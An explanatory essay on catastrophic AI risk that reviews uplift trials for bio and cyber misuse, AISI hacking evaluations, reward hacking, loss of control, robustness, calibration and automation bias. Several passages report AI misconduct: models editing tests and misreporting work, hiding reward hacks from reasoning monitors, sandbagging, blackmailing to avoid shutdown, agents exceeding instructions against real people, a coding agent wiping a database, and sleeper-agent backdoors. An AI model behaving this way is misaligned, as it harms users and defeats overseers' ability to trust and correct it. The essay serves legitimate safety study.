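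Gupta and colleagues at Amazon got a more mixed result. They asked people with a little relevant education to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks with at least 100 casualties in invented scenarios. Some planned with a model that Amazon had not yet released, some without it, and some first without it and then with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them, and sometimes rated the instructions as good as an expert's. But the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. The participants also only had to write plans, and an attack with 100 casualties would be far smaller than a catastrophe in the primer's sense.

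A trial's result also depends on its baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the AI developer Reflection in November 2026, describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with help from either the new Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its result wasn't statistically significant. Comparing a new model with an existing one makes sense for a company deciding whether its own release would add to the danger. But if every developer did the same, each new model might add only a little to the last one while novices became able to do far more than they once could with a search engine.

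Trained biologists may also be a greater worry than novices. According to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had blocked five cases in which scientists used its Claude models for worrying biological research. This doesn't prove that any of them meant harm. But a trained biologist already has the hands-on skills that the novices lacked, and could gain most from the computer work at which AI is strongest, which trials of novices can't measure.

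### Hacking

Progress has been faster in computer security, where AI can carry out the whole task without a laboratory. AISI's 2025 report already found that the best models completed half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024, and that one model was the first to complete some tasks that would normally require a human with ten years' experience. Models still struggled with long attacks. In a simulated network with nine stages, they increasingly got through the easiest of the first three stages but usually failed at the other two.

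A year later, AISI ran a much harder simulation called Zero Energy, a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed in every attempt. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

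The rise from no successes to constant success looks like emergence, and the p^10 example suggests how it could happen. Breaking into a network takes many steps, so a model that gets moderately better at each one, or better at recovering from mistakes, can go from almost never finishing to almost always finishing. Anyone who judged GPT-5.6 Sol only by completed break-ins would have had little warning of the rise that followed.

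The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the models this way. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still took the result seriously, writing in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

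Actual criminals may be slower to change their methods. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reported that, as of January 2026, criminals and state-linked hackers still relied mainly on phishing, stolen passwords and known software flaws, because those methods worked and paid well. The experts it consulted also expected AI to help defenders find and fix flaws. More capable models therefore don't automatically favor attackers, but a hospital with old equipment and two IT staff may take months to fix a flaw that an attacker can exploit in an afternoon.

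### Whether the 2024 statement still holds

The primer stated in June 2024 that deep learning didn't yet significantly alter catastrophic risk in any one domain. This was reasonable at the time but quickly became outdated. In mid-2024, AISI saw the first model outperform human experts at troubleshooting experiments, and later that year it saw the first feasible AI-written protocols.

As of December 2026, the statement is very hard to defend for computer security. A model can break into a reasonably secure simulated network for about $50, so skill and labor limit attackers who can get around the safeguards much less than they used to. Breaking into a company still falls far short of a catastrophe in the primer's sense. The damage depends on what the network controls, and a breach matters more at a water company or a bank clearing system than at a furniture shop.

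The statement is probably out of date in biology too, but the evidence is less direct. AI now gives novices substantial help with planning and analysis, but the best laboratory trial tested models that are more than a year old. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026), a review, describes evidence that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. A beginner could still fail with accurate guidance, and Reflection is only in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. A government would take a considerable risk by waiting for those results before improving its defenses, since an outbreak is very harmful and better defenses would also help against natural diseases.

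### The same abilities without a malicious user

Most misuse falls under this dimension of the primer's scheme. A would-be attacker has the intention but lacks the means, which new capabilities can supply. For this reason, the trials measure how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, and developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. Some people get past the refusals with adversarial attacks, which belong to the technical dimension.

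The same abilities also make misalignment more dangerous. The complaint-closing chatbot from earlier could do only limited harm by wearing customers down. If it could also break into networks, it might delete complaints from the regulator's database because that was the quickest way to close them. Nobody would have asked it to, so a filter that looks for malicious requests from users would probably miss it.

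AISI tests for some abilities that matter mainly in such cases. On its tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, though the tests were simpler than copying itself in practice would be. AISI also found that models could deliberately underperform on tests when told to. As of December 2025, it had no evidence that any model had spontaneously tried to do either. Latent capabilities would be especially hard to discover if a misaligned model hid them, because better prompts might not bring them out.

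In 2026, AI agents exceeded their instructions during one of AISI's own hacking evaluations. AISI had given them internet access to match the tools an attacker would have, and in a small number of runs they took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming most of its testing, including tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of the agents. Both measures restrict what an agent can do whether or not anyone intends harm, so they can help against misalignment in a way that refusing malicious requests can't.

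## Technical failures, including misalignment

The agents in AISI's hacking evaluation acted against real people without an attacker telling them to. Drexel and Withers put failures of this sort under their second dimension, technical safety challenges. Two of its six issues, robustness and calibration, are roughly reliability problems that engineers will fix in time, but better engineering can make an alignment problem worse.

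### Alignment and specification gaming

Developers can seldom measure exactly what they want, such as helpful customer service or sound software, so they train models on something they can count, like closed complaints or passed tests. Training then strengthens whatever behavior raises the count, including specification gaming (also called reward hacking), in which a model raises the count without doing what its developers wanted.

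Suppose the complaint-closing chatbot from earlier earns one point for each complaint it closes, whether by solving the customer's problem or by stalling until the customer gives up. The company then upgrades it.

| Version | Closed per hour by solving | Closed per hour by stalling | Method that training favors | Customers helped per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 4 | Solving | 5 |
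| Upgraded | 8 | 12 | Stalling | 0 |

The upgrade improved both skills. The chatbot's score rose from 5 points an hour to 12, while the number of customers it helped fell from five to zero. The reward was flawed from the start, but the original version was too bad at stalling for the flaw to matter.

Suppose the company now has staff review the chats. They catch one in ten cases of stalling and deduct five points for each. Stalling then earns 12 × (1 − 0.1 × 5) = 6 points an hour, less than the 8 points for solving problems, so training should favor solving again. But if the chatbot finds a style of stalling that reviewers notice only half as often, it earns 12 × (1 − 0.05 × 5) = 9 points, more than it would for solving problems, so penalizing the stalling that reviewers catch also encourages concealment.

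Google saw something similar in a real model. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

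If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while unmentioned ones would have risen from 11 to 46. Somebody who read only the reasoning would have reported a modest improvement. The run was small and didn't feed into any product. In a similar run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore likely made the model mention fewer of its hacks, and Google cites the episode as a reason for not penalizing what its models write in their reasoning.

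In 2025, models were already gaming their objectives in ordinary use. The CNAS working paper on alignment, which Withers co-wrote, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally changed a program's tests so that its failed attempt seemed to succeed, even when its instructions ruled this out. OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes claimed, in conversations typical of real use, to have done things that its own reasoning showed it hadn't.

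### Where the misbehavior comes from

Withers and his co-authors put much of the blame on a change in training. Since late 2024, more of the progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards models for completing tasks and so can reward completing them by any means available. Before that, models gained most of their abilities by learning to predict text, which doesn't reward this behavior.

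Google DeepMind researchers, by contrast, found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits seemed to come from pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, combined with fine-tuning, when it imitates example answers. They hadn't expected this, and they warn that it may not hold for other models or even for later versions of Gemini. Both accounts could be partly right, since reinforcement learning might teach a model to cheat on tests while earlier training shapes most of its other behavior.

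If rewards cause most of the trouble, an auditor should examine how the developer scored the model's work. If earlier training stages do, the texts and example answers matter more. People have mostly argued this point without measurements, but Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

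A model that learns to cheat on one kind of task can also behave worse on others. In experiments that Withers and his co-authors describe, Anthropic found that models that had learned reward hacking became more prone to deception, sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Standard safety training made these models appear aligned on prompts like those used in that training, but they stayed misaligned on other tasks. When researchers told the models during training that reward hacking was acceptable, they still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to general misconduct, apparently because they hadn't learned to treat it as breaking a rule.

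Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested for misalignment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be in a test in more than 80 percent of some alignment tests, compared with less than 10 percent for the previous model. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. A good score may therefore partly reflect the model's awareness that it is being tested.

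In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, leading models regularly blackmailed an invented executive to avoid being shut down. Critics fairly objected that the setup was unrealistic, and the researchers conceded that a real model was unlikely to meet so many cues at once. When CNAS published the working paper in March 2026, the worst misbehavior had occurred in experiments. The objection to such results is weaker now, because *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) lists cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, among the things that Claude and other AI systems have done.

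Developers can make progress on misalignment. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 were especially prone to reward hacking, and both companies later released more capable models that misbehaved less. But that improvement took deliberate alignment work. Withers and his co-authors judge that such work sometimes keeps up with new capabilities and sometimes falls behind.

Misalignment could lead to catastrophe through an ordinary military project. For example, a planning system might be trained to win simulated battles, with a score that doesn't include the risk of nuclear escalation. It might learn to recommend destroying the enemy's early-warning radars in the first hour, which is good tactics, but the enemy might mistake the loss of its radars for the start of a nuclear attack.

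A misaligned model that helps build other models could do more lasting damage. AI systems now write training code, generate training data and help evaluate their successors. A system that favored its own tendencies in this work could pass them on to a more capable model, and people might not notice for several model generations.

### Loss of control

The CNAS primer lists loss of control beside alignment, but definitions of loss of control vary widely. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) wrote a playbook on the subject at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and other dangerous behavior. They compare two definitions from long expert consultations.

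The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which accompanies the AI Act, refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review for governments, sets a stricter standard, describing systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

In one real incident, a coding agent wiped a company's entire production database after its user had told it to change nothing. This meets the EU definition of loss of control, read literally, because the user had failed to direct the agent reliably, but it doesn't meet the Safety Report's definition, because people regained control easily. Stix and colleagues doubt that the EU's drafters meant to include such cases, since the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, one with a significant effect on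 the EU market.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to find out what researchers usually mean by "loss of control." They found 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They then defined three degrees of loss of control by severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop).

| Degree | Meaning | Estimated cost | Example | Scenarios out of 12 |
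|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion | A shopping agent buys an item when the user asked it only to find the cheapest one | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm, which people can contain with difficulty | From $1.4 billion up to an existential catastrophe | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and recovery is slow | 8 |
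| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm that nobody can contain | About $550 trillion | Human extinction | 4 |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 assessment by the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted this for inflation to $1.4 billion. They plotted the scenarios on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, where the score is 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴). Each tenfold increase in cost adds nearly seven points. The boundary is at 62, and the cheapest scenario, at $30 billion, is at 71.

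The graph is less informative than it looks. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so its two axes show one measurement. They acknowledge that cost is an imperfect proxy, and that extinction may be overrepresented because it is unusually easy to quantify. The number of scenarios reflects what researchers write about, which can differ a lot from what is likely. The playbook also leaves out gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues described, because its outcome is too uncertain.

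I would also be wary of excluding small incidents just because the published scenarios all involve serious damage, since few people would bother to write a detailed scenario about a deleted database. Stix and colleagues allow that some deviations may be early warnings of worse ones. A minor incident can have the same cause as a disaster, and the amount of damage depends mostly on what the system happened to have access to.

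Still, the degrees are useful alongside the primer's scale of crises. Most catastrophes in the primer's sense would count as bounded losses of control if a runaway system caused them. The bounded category is very broad, ranging from an expensive computer failure to a world war, and the primer's distinction between a disaster and a catastrophe would help divide it.

Loss of control is an outcome, whereas alignment, robustness and calibration are properties of a system. Its two possible triggers, according to Stix and colleagues, are misalignment and a "pure malfunction", in which nothing is wrong with the system's goal. For example, a broken update could disable a shutdown command while the model keeps doing exactly what its developers trained it to do. An official who saw loss of control only as an alignment problem would overlook such malfunctions.

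Because researchers don't agree on which capabilities lead to loss of control, Stix and colleagues concentrate on what people can limit from outside:

- deployment context, meaning the task and the setting in which a system works
- affordances, meaning the tools and resources it can use to affect the world
- permissions, meaning what it may do with them

A hospital can limit what an AI assistant does without understanding how the model works. It might let the assistant arrange appointments but keep it away from intensive care (context), connect it to the calendar but not to the drug cabinet (affordances), and let it propose a cancellation but not make one (permissions).

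But each limit also makes the system less useful. An assistant that can cancel appointments by itself saves more staff time, and an intelligence system that can search every file will find more connections. Withers and his co-authors expect that the pressure to relax these limits will grow as models improve. Stix and colleagues expect the same, and think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have enough access and ability that a single trigger could cause a loss of control.

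### Robustness

Training adjusts a model only to do well on inputs like the limited set of examples it learns from. Its answers to very different inputs can be almost anything.

For example, a model might learn to spot damaged bridges from photographs taken in dry weather. Nearly every damaged bridge in them has visible rust stains, so the model learns to rely on the stains. After a flood, mud covers the stains, and the model passes a bridge that is about to collapse. The model may have scored 98 percent in testing, but the test photographs were also taken in dry weather.

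Older warning systems have failed in a similar way. In October 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon, and its computers classified them as a large Soviet missile attack. The radar was working, but its designers hadn't prepared it for echoes from the moon.

National security work makes this problem harder, because war is full of situations that nobody has recorded before, and an enemy will try to create more of them. Wider use adds the danger that many systems will fail at once. If twenty banks use trading models that all learned from the same calm decade, one unfamiliar day could make all of them sell together. That could start the kind of financial meltdown that Drexel and Withers describe, whereas an error at a single bank might only be an emergency. Withers and his co-authors recommend that agencies buy from at least two independent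 developers for sensitive work, mainly to guard against shared misalignment, but doing so would also reduce shared blind spots.

An AI system can fail on unfamiliar inputs because it has learned the wrong goal, even when its skills are robust. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. "Catalyzing Crisis" cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got past the unfamiliar obstacles, but it ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end. This differs from specification gaming because the reward itself was correct, but the training levels gave the agent no reason to distinguish "reach the coin" from "go right".

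### Calibration

Every model makes mistakes, so it matters whether its confidence gives any warning of them. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which it assigns a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. A common measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts predictions into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

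ECE = Σ (number in group / total number) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model judges whether 20 cargo ships are carrying illegal weapons, and inspectors then check every ship.

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap in percentage points | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 20 | 5 |
| 95% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 25 | 12.5 |

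The expected calibration error is 17.5 percentage points, which is bad. It would matter most if the coast guard inspected ships only when the model was less than 90 percent confident, because the ten predictions at 95 percent would then go unchecked, and three of them are wrong.

A low calibration error doesn't prove that a model is useful. The model in the table was right 13 times out of 20, so if it had stated 65 percent confidence every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but nobody could have used its confidence to decide which ships to inspect.

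The average can also hide the cases that matter most for a catastrophe. A warning system might make 10,000 judgments, of which 9,990 are routine and perfectly calibrated. In the other ten, it might report a missile attack with 99 percent confidence and be wrong every time. Those ten would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the average calibration error (10/10,000 × 99), so the system would still get an excellent score. The computers at Thule reportedly put the certainty of an attack at 99.9 percent. Officers had other reasons to doubt it, including that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

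More capable models aren't automatically better calibrated. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated after learning to predict text, but that its calibration got noticeably worse during the later training that turned it into an assistant. Developers can measure and correct this fairly easily when they have plenty of past cases to check against, but there are few past cases of nuclear attacks or engineered pandemics.

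### Adversarial attacks

A robustness failure usually happens because the world presents something unusual. In an adversarial attack, a person picks the unusual input on purpose. The standard definition starts with an input x, its correct answer y and a model f. The attacker looks for a small change δ that makes the model's error as large as possible:

maximize L(f(x + δ), y), where the size of δ is at most ε

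Here L measures the error, and ε is a limit that keeps the change small enough for a person to overlook.

Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect on an image classifier. A very simple classifier might multiply each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. A change of 0.01 to every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, is hard to see. If each change goes in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, which could easily change the classifier's answer. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by only about 0.01. Because the chosen changes have a hundred times the effect of random noise of the same size, a test with random noise would reveal very little about the danger.

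This is also why average accuracy is a poor guide to security. A model that fails on one input in a million is very reliable in normal use, but an attacker needs to find only one such input and can then use it repeatedly. In a war, such an attack could cause a system to mistake a civilian airliner for a bomber.

Attacks on language models usually change the wording of a prompt, often to get an answer that the model should refuse. Google's report therefore discusses adversarial robustness under its safeguards against misuse, in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological harm. Drexel and Withers list such attacks as a technical failure, which is also fair because, though deliberate, they exploit a weakness in the model.

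An attacker can also tamper with a model's training. Anthropic researchers simulated this by training "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger makes them act harmfully. The models passed standard safety tests, and the hidden behavior survived later safety training. Withers and his co-authors note that such a model can look much like a misaligned one from the outside, even though someone caused the fault deliberately.

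### Explainability and interpretability

Engineers can read the rules in conventional software to work out why it failed, but a neural network can have trillions of numerical parameters, set during training, and no engineer can identify an intention by reading them. This opacity may never cause a catastrophe by itself, but it makes other faults harder to find before an accident and harder to diagnose afterward, when a government may have to decide within hours whether to switch off the same model everywhere else.

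Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a network, and they can now explain some narrow behaviors quite well. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave a small Claude model 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about the level of guessing. They traced most of the drop to a single internal feature, a pattern of activity associated with refusing requests, which kept the model from attending to the correct option. Weakening that feature raised accuracy to 93 percent. This is strong evidence about the cause because changing the suspected part changed the behavior, though the behavior was very simple and the researchers presented the work as preliminary.

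Other tools detect concepts that a model uses but doesn't write down. When asked for the currency of the country whose capital is Lima, a model might represent "Peru" partway through its computation and then write only "sol". In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved "lens" that finds such intermediate steps more reliably than earlier versions. Such a tool could be valuable if a model cheats without mentioning it, as the one in Google's training run did.

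These tools fall well short of a full explanation. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to understand fully how neural networks work. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full explanation had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already uses such tools to help monitor its models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defense.

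The change is partly because written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also needs to explain actual incidents, and investigators want to know what was happening inside a model when it acted.

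Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already scaled back its goals in a similar way, as Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Goodfire, an interpretability company, is more optimistic and argues that the individual units of these networks are easier to understand than researchers had assumed. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), Goodfire's researchers found that discarding the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. If a small fraction of the activations accounts for most of a model's performance, there is less to explain. But outsiders can't tell whether this holds for leading models whose designs are secret.

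### Failures of competence and failures of aim

Suppose a navy uses an AI system to listen for submarines, and the system misses one. The submarine may have been under ice that made unfamiliar noises, which would be a failure of robustness. If the system also reported 97 percent confidence that the area was empty, it was badly calibrated. The enemy may have designed a sound to fool it. Or the navy may have trained it with a large penalty for false alarms, so it learned not to report contacts that would be hard to confirm.

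The remedies differ. Recordings from under the ice would help with unfamiliar noises, and checking past predictions would help with overconfidence. Both are failures of competence, and a better model may well have fewer of them. An enemy's trick is harder to classify, because a better model may resist old tricks while the enemy uses better models to find new ones. If the penalty is the cause, a more capable system might get even better at predicting which contacts nobody will be able to confirm, and so at staying silent without anyone noticing.

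Misalignment can also be harder to find in a test. A navy would normally test the system on contacts it had confirmed, and a system that reports only confirmable contacts would do very well on those. An unreliable system misses submarines more or less at random, so a second patrol might find what the first one missed, but a misaligned system would fail to report the same kinds of submarine on every patrol.

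Misalignment is sometimes hard to distinguish from incompetence. A model that doesn't understand an instruction may look misaligned, and greater competence would then help. An agency can run a rough check by comparing a weaker and a stronger version of a system on both the training score and the result the agency wants. If both measures improve, the problem was probably incompetence. If the score rises while the real result gets worse, as with the upgraded chatbot, the agency should stop upgrading and change the objective. The check works only if somebody can measure the real result independently, which for the navy means finding submarines by some other method.

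## Putting AI into complex systems

In December 1999, NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander although the landing legs and the software both worked as specified. The legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded, which was normal. The software treated the signals as proof of a landing, as it was required to, and shut off the engines while the spacecraft was still in the air. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, uses the crash to show that a system can be unsafe even when all of its parts are perfectly reliable. Leveson is an MIT professor who has worked on the safety of complex systems for about 40 years.

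The primer's third dimension covers what can go wrong when people build AI into systems that are already hard to run. Five of its eight issues concern the people who work with the AI, and the other three concern how problems spread. All eight can arise without a misaligned AI system, and some can arise even when the AI has no faults.

### Normal accidents and high-reliability organizations

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of such failures in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow argued that a system with both tight coupling and complex interactions will eventually have a serious accident, however well people run it. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see. He called such accidents "normal" because they come from the way the system is built, although they may be rare.

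A university has complex interactions but loose coupling. If two classes turn up for the same room, somebody finds another room. An assembly line is tightly coupled, but the workers can see why a stoppage at one station halts the next. A nuclear power station has both complex interactions and tight coupling. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel made the valve appear closed, because it showed only whether the valve had been signaled to close. Other instruments seemed to show too much water in the system, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted.

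Designers miss such combinations because there are so many. A system with 10 parts has 45 pairs that might interact, and one with 100 parts has 4,950. An accident may take three or four parts acting together, and there are far more of those combinations than anyone can test. Safety devices add parts too, so a backup can create a new way for the system to fail.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were more optimistic. In the 1980s they studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations that had very few serious accidents for such dangerous work. These "high-reliability organizations" trained constantly, kept spare capacity and let junior staff stop an operation that looked unsafe. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described the habits these organizations shared, including "sensitivity to operations", or close attention to what is happening rather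 than what was planned. The primer's "eroded sensitivity to operations" is the loss of this habit.

The disagreement is hard to settle, because a long record without accidents could reflect skill or luck. Perrow's supporters can say that the accident hasn't happened yet, and his opponents can say that any organization that has one wasn't highly reliable. But both theories give reasons to be careful with AI. A model whose workings nobody understands makes interactions more complex, and a model that acts in milliseconds tightens coupling. AI can also weaken the defense that the Berkeley researchers admired, since staff who no longer do the work by hand have less chance to notice anything odd. AI could also help, for example by comparing a valve's indicator light with the temperature of the pipe behind it, if the operators understand what the tool does.

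In August 2017, sailors on the destroyer USS John S. McCain were dividing the steering and engine controls between two consoles when they moved the steering to the wrong one without noticing. The helmsman thought the steering had failed, and the ship turned into the path of an oil tanker. Ten sailors died in the collision. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, notes that the Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations also found problems with the navigation software. In its own review, the Navy said that designers tend to add automation without considering its effect on operators who trained on older equipment. *Machine Failing* argues that the dominant theories of accidents overlook how militaries buy and develop their software. This correction is useful because better habits among the crew can only partly make up for a confusing console.

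### Automation bias and trust

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. A Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to accept that classification. CNAS (2017) attributes both incidents to a complex mix of human and machine failures. Automation bias is a plausible factor when a crew has so little time, because checking the computer's answer takes longer than accepting it.

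People can also trust machines too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both tendencies in a national-security setting. They gave an identification task to a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, varying whether the advice came from a human or an AI system and how competent the adviser was supposed to be. They preregistered the study, which limits selective reporting.

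People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little more knowledge, then leveled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could increase automation bias if it gave operators enough knowledge to feel confident but too little to recognize a bad answer. This is an inference from comparing different people, since the experiment didn't follow anyone through a course.

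Survey respondents from the general public are also a poor substitute for a trained crew. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the public with people at the US Military Academy at West Point, and found that the military group had better calibrated views of AI and was less prone to automation bias. The study concludes that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce the bias. It also says that commanders' organizational decisions can create similar risks, even if no individual operator is biased.

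*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, supports that point by comparing the Army's Patriot air-defense system with the Navy's AEGIS. Organizations can use the same technology very differently depending on their training, doctrine and procedures, and these choices can build in automation bias. If the rules let the computer fire unless someone objects within seconds, the crew will mostly let it fire, whatever its members think.

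The right amount of trust also depends on how rare the event is. Suppose a warning system catches every real missile attack but gives a false alarm once every two years, and a real attack comes once a century. There will be 50 false alarms for every real one, so each alarm has only about a 2 percent chance of being real. Officers should doubt nearly all of them, but they can't make a habit of ignoring them, because the real one matters enormously. Good calibration would help, and so would evidence that doesn't depend on the same sensors.

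### The lumberjack effect

The lumberjack effect predicts that more automation improves performance while the machine works and worsens it when the machine fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this claim in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The claim rests mainly on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by several of the same researchers. "DOA" stands for degree of automation. A machine that highlights a symptom has a low degree, one that also diagnoses the illness has a higher one, and one that chooses and gives the treatment has a higher one still.

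The experiments measured performance in too many ways for a simple average, so the meta-analysis ranked the systems within each experiment and used a correlation called Kendall's tau. Tau is +1 if more automation always went with better performance, −1 if it always went with worse performance, and 0 if there was no consistent direction.

| Measure | Average tau | Tau where automation moved from analyzing to choosing actions |
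|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | +0.68 |
| Performance after the automation failed | −0.34 | −0.90 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 | not given |

People coped much worse with a failure when the machine had been choosing what to do than when it had only been analyzing information. A designer could therefore keep operators in practice by leaving some decisions to them. But the figure of −0.90 should be treated with caution, because only two of the six experiments that covered both kinds of automation appear to have measured performance after a failure. The full set of experiments is also limited, since most participants were students and none had practiced with failing automation beforehand.

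Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effect with expert operators in a full nuclear-plant simulator and found no support for it. They share Perrow's view that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so they doubt that laboratory results carry over to complex systems.

Wickens and his co-authors reply that the simulator study tested a different kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed while the software meant to help the operators kept working, and that software might well have helped them deal with the valve. They also point out that the study had only eight crews in each condition and didn't measure routine performance, and that the operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect. These are good reasons not to treat the study as a refutation. But experiments on students still aren't evidence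 about nuclear operators, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces.

Automation can improve average performance even when the lumberjack effect is strong. Suppose a radar crew working by hand finds 90 of every 100 aircraft. With automation it finds 99, but on the one day in a hundred when the automation fails, the crew is out of practice and finds only 60. Its average is then 0.99 × 99 + 0.01 × 60, or about 98.6. But in a war the enemy will try to make the automation fail on the day of the attack. If it succeeds, the crew will find 60 of every 100 aircraft that day, instead of the 90 it would have found had it always worked by hand.

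### Deskilling

The most discussed recent evidence on lost skills comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who had begun using an AI system that points out possible polyps during bowel examinations. They compared only examinations done without the AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

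Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. Afterward, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. The drop was six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5), according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*. It remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

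Detection fell at every center, so a local accident is a less likely explanation, though The Hospitalist reports that the drop varied greatly in size. The study was observational and did not randomly assign patients to examinations without AI once the tool was available, so those patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that the adjustment missed. The doctors may also have been busier or more tired.

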